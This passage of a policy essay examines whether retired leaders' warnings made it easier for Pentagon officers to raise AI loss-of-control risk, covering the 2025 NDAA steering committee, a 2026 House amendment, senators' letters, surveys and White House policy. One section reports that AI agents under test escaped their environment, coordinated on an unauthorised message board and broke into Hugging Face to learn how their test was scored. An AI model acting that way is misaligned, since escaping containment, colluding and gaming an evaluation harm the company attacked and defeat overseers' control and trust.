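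A yearly count of articles on AGI in the service journals would be a better test, if it separated articles about rivalry with China from articles about losing control. The most useful period runs from late October 2025, when Mullen's name was on the statement, to early July 2026, just before the Hugging Face break-in. If articles on loss of control became more frequent in those eight months and cited retired leaders, that would support the theory of cover. An increase that began only after the break-in would suggest that the break-in mattered more, although publishing delays would make the timing uncertain by a few months.

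### The steering committee

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) gives the committee almost the same membership as the final law does, and sets the same deadline of 1 April 2026 for establishing it. Rounds introduced the bill almost twelve weeks before the October statement, so Mullen's signature cannot have prompted the idea.

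In early December, House and Senate negotiators put a revised version into the annual defence authorisation bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The authorisation bill became law on 18 December. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), differs from Rounds's bill in several ways.

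| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| First duty | Analyse how AI models might reach AGI | Form a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails for human decision-making, and a study of people's ability to override AI |
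| Definition of AGI | Matches or exceeds human intelligence on most cognitive tasks | None |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |

The committee also has to assess whether rivals are pursuing AGI, work out how advanced AI would affect future commanders, and propose defences against an enemy's AI. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the deputy heads of the services and of the National Guard Bureau, so Congress has ordered seven serving generals and admirals to think about AGI. This protects the lieutenant colonel better than Mullen's signature does, because she can tell her general that Congress has assigned the same subject to their own service's second-ranking officer.

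The October statement appeared between the two versions, so it could have influenced the new language on risk and human override, but the two texts don't show who proposed the changes or when. The new language also concerns commanders who use AI, which is closer to Shanahan's worry than to the ban Mullen endorsed. The guardrails have to preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical".

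Lobbying is another possible explanation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) listed the committee among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. But lobbyists like to claim credit, and the provision ARI specifically said it helped save in the final negotiations was a different one, on assessing AI models. Still, ARI was working on the defence bill itself, whereas the thirty-word statement Mullen signed didn't mention the Pentagon.

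It is hard to tell whether the committee has done anything. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (*The NDAA*, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that it had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so the committee may have been working quietly. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and it could satisfy the law by meeting three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027.

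Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy senior members will pass the work to subordinates, who might write enough to satisfy Congress and put off the difficult questions. This might be an opportunity for the lieutenant colonel, because officers of her rank often draft such reports and she could write about loss of control as part of her assigned work. The Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part, so outsiders will be able to see whether the Pentagon's leaders treat loss of control as a danger in itself or mainly as a problem an enemy's AI might cause.

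### Harrigan's amendment

Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, wanted the next defence bill to go much further. His proposal, dated 16 June 2026, would put the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in charge of an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

The officer's staff would review industry, scientific and classified documents about AGI, including the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They would then define several tiers of AGI based on abilities that include acting autonomously, deceiving people strategically and doing research that produces more powerful AI. The definitions would fill a gap in the December law. Without them, the lieutenant colonel could say "AGI" and her general could think she meant a better chatbot.

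Harrigan also wanted war games about crises that AGI might cause, and plans for how the government would respond together with AI companies and the owners of large computing clusters. The staff would have to check whether the Pentagon had the legal authority and people to carry out those plans. Within a year, the AI officer would have to draw up a plan for adding the findings to the military's contingency plans.

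The clause most useful to the lieutenant colonel would require every general and admiral to take a course that included the path to AGI and the "safety, alignment, and control challenges" of military AI, so her general would have heard about loss of control before he saw her slide. Harrigan wanted much of the knowledge to come from specialists, so at least half the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would also go on assignments of at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories and companies.

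However, the amendment also requires the Pentagon to assess whether it should build AGI itself, in a centralised and highly secure project. Much of the rest of the amendment concerns China. Harrigan evidently thought that AGI could be dangerous but that America might need to build it. A general who took his whole course could end up further from Mullen's position than before.

After a member files an amendment with the Rules Committee, the committee has to allow a vote on it, the House has to adopt it, and negotiators have to keep it in the version they agree with the Senate. In July, Basumallik and colleagues described the House and Senate versions of the bill without mentioning Harrigan's initiative. But they were writing about the committees' drafts, so the omission doesn't show what the House did with it. The amendment is therefore evidence only of what one congressman wanted, not of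 any change at the Pentagon.

The drafts included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. If Congress keeps them, officers could get a reporting channel like the one the Navy gave its pilots. That may help cautious officers more than a course for generals would.

### Whom officials cite

If retired leaders made it politically safer for officials to act, officials should sometimes cite them. Rounds's bill, the December law and Harrigan's amendment don't mention any retired leaders, but this is only weak evidence against such an effect, because legislators rarely name the people who persuaded them in legislation.

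A letter is more informative, because its writer can mention anyone he likes. On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Hegseth about what the steering committee should study. He credited "many experts" with the prediction that AI may soon match or surpass people, and named no retired leader (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He also recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before.

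One of Banks's questions was whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly. In June he told the administration that the government should consider AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Self-improvement is an important step in most arguments that people could lose control of AI. Banks raised this part of the case for catastrophe without an admiral's help, although in March he mainly wanted to know whether self-improvement would give China or America a lasting lead.

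Banks's March letter names no retired leader, which is weak evidence that their warnings didn't influence him. As a rough calculation, suppose a reader had thought it 50% likely that the warnings influenced him, and 30% likely that he would name a retired leader if they had. The missing name should then lower the first estimate from 50% to 41%. It would take seven independent letters of this kind to bring it below 10%.

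A proper search would check hearing transcripts, speeches and staff-college papers for serving officers who cite Mullen, Browne or another retired leader on the danger of AI. It would still miss citations made in private, which matter most to the theory. If an officer quoted Mullen in a closed briefing and her commander took her seriously, the endorsement would have worked without leaving a public record.

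Some former officers can press the Pentagon directly as members of Congress. Officials take a greater risk in ignoring them than in ignoring signatories of an open letter, because Congress has a say over their budget. At a hearing on military AI in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican and retired Air Force brigadier general, complained that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). His complaint was about accountability, not extinction, and came five months before the October statement.

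### What else made the subject easier to raise

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library where developers store and share models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

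The break-in quickly reached the security press. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) opened with the agents' escape, complained that barely anyone had treated it as a scandal, and argued for stronger federal oversight. It described the agents as stealing an answer key, but METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That is no more reassuring, since the agents attacked a real company to find out.

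An officer could use the break-in much as pilots used the Navy's videos, because it has a date and a victim and doesn't require anyone to imagine a future machine. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, argued that an AI that hacks websites and damages systems could threaten the Pentagon as much as any other organisation, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. But the break-in supports only a limited warning, because people regained control. It also happened too late to explain the steering committee, Banks's letters or Harrigan's amendment.

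A survey published on 2 September suggests that many people in national security were already worried. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned more than 100 practitioners, including retired flag officers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority placed the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. In *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, whose headline refers to the chance that humans lose control of AI, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that nearly half the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

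If the lieutenant colonel's colleagues privately share her fear, she may be overestimating the chance of ridicule, and she could learn this from a published survey. But the respondents here were specialists who chose to answer questions about AI, and "dozens" could mean a quarter of them or most of them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October statement, supported the survey, so a sceptical general would have reason to ask how the researchers found their respondents.

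Ten days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed calls for a slowdown, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. These men know the technology, so an officer can cite them, unlike Mullen, on how the danger would arise as well as on the danger itself. But the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year, so citing Amodei might annoy a general more than it reassured him.

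The public was alarmed as well. More than 60% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone, in a Politico poll that Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) described in September. Small changes in wording can produce very different answers to such a question, and people may have meant little by "moderately likely". Even so, whatever Mullen thinks, an officer is unlikely to seem eccentric for raising a danger that most voters say they fear.

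The White House did the most to make the word "superintelligence" ordinary. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 29 September the administration published an executive order and a voluntary agreement with AI companies, both of which used the term (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A week later Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took charge of the President's AI policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

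Clayton leads the President's new Super Intelligence Force, which met for the first time in October. Its members agreed to address risks in cyber security, biological security and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. They will commission a report from the President's science advisers and arrange for AI companies to warn the government about breaches. An officer who wants to discuss control of AI can now say that the country's most senior intelligence official is working on it, so she no longer needs to cite a retired official.

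### Pressure in the other direction

The administration does not favour slowing AI development, despite official interest in superintelligence. Trump has rejected more regulation because he thinks it would help China, and called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". He also said advanced AI would stay under human control, Népszava reported.

The Pentagon's leaders took the same position. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, conceded that any technology carries risks, but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This doesn't answer people who want an international pause, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill for a pause that day and had called on Trump and Xi to negotiate one. But Stanley's wording would discourage a serving officer from supporting a slowdown, because it associates slowing AI with giving up weapons,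 and General Butler found that the Pentagon had little patience for disarmament.

Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, told Politico that winning the AI race was probably among the country's most important tasks, both militarily and economically, and that America could not lose it. Népszava placed his remark after the calls for a slowdown, and an Air Force officer would probably read it as a reply to those calls. An officer could accept what he said and still argue that losing control of a superintelligent system would be the worst way to lose the race, but she would have to explain why her own service secretary had not mentioned that risk.

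These officials also depend on the technology. Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used AI before. He had written in June that xAI's Grok helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran. A service that has just used AI in a war has more to lose from doubts about it than it did when Zweibelson wrote. It also has more experience of what can go wrong, and some officers may find it easier to discuss control in terms of systems they have used.

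Hegseth began putting pressure on the department in January, when he promised a "wartime approach" to people who block progress on AI. According to the Department of War's website, he also said the Pentagon now treated delays from testing and evaluation as operational risks, and he gave a "SWAT team" the power to waive rules that Congress had not written into law. Testers are most likely to notice a system that evades its operators' instructions. If the leadership treats their caution as an obstacle, testers may become less willing to report small failures and even less willing to discuss large ones.

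The office responsible for cautious use of AI is also understaffed. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and management for Congress. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. A working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reported that the council still lacked a charter when the auditors published their findings on 14 October.

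Officials attributed the gap in the council's meetings to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The council resumed in August 2025, two months before retired leaders signed the October statement, so their signatures did not revive it. It was also not a forum for discussing catastrophic risk. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Pentagon adopted "Responsible AI" partly to speed up the use of AI by making systems trustworthy. An officer worried about loss of control could raise the concern with the council, but its members would be more used to hearing about unreliable software.

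### Discussing superintelligence and calling it a catastrophe

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The lieutenant colonel can therefore use the term on a slide without anyone finding it funny, but her general may think she means the software he already uses. If she means AI that greatly outperforms everyone at almost everything, she has to explain that she means more than the President does, and the general might still find that idea funny.

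By late 2026, serving officers could discuss superintelligence with official support if they asked whether China was close to AGI, how a company should report a breach, or whether a commander could override a machine. They had much less support for saying that a company might permanently lose control of AI, killing a large part of humanity. Saying that nobody should build superintelligence would also contradict the President's policy.

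Suppose she prepares two slides, one about China reaching AGI first and one about an American company losing control. She puts the chance of ridicule at 5% for the first and 25% for the second. Given the values she assigned earlier to speaking and ridicule, she accepts a chance of up to 20%, so she shows the first slide and deletes the second. Anyone counting mentions of AGI in Pentagon briefings would record an improvement, even though she still hadn't said what worried her.

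Party politics made the second slide riskier. AI became an issue in the autumn's congressional elections, with Sanders and several Democrats calling for restraint and the Republican President opposing it. Concern about AI still crossed party lines. Banks worried about self-improving AI, and Steve Bannon had signed the same statement as Mullen. In October 2025 an officer could have described that statement as an unusual alliance of left and right, but a year later her general might have thought first of Sanders's bill. Mullen's name may therefore have protected her less in late 2026 than when he signed, even though far more people were discussing the subject.
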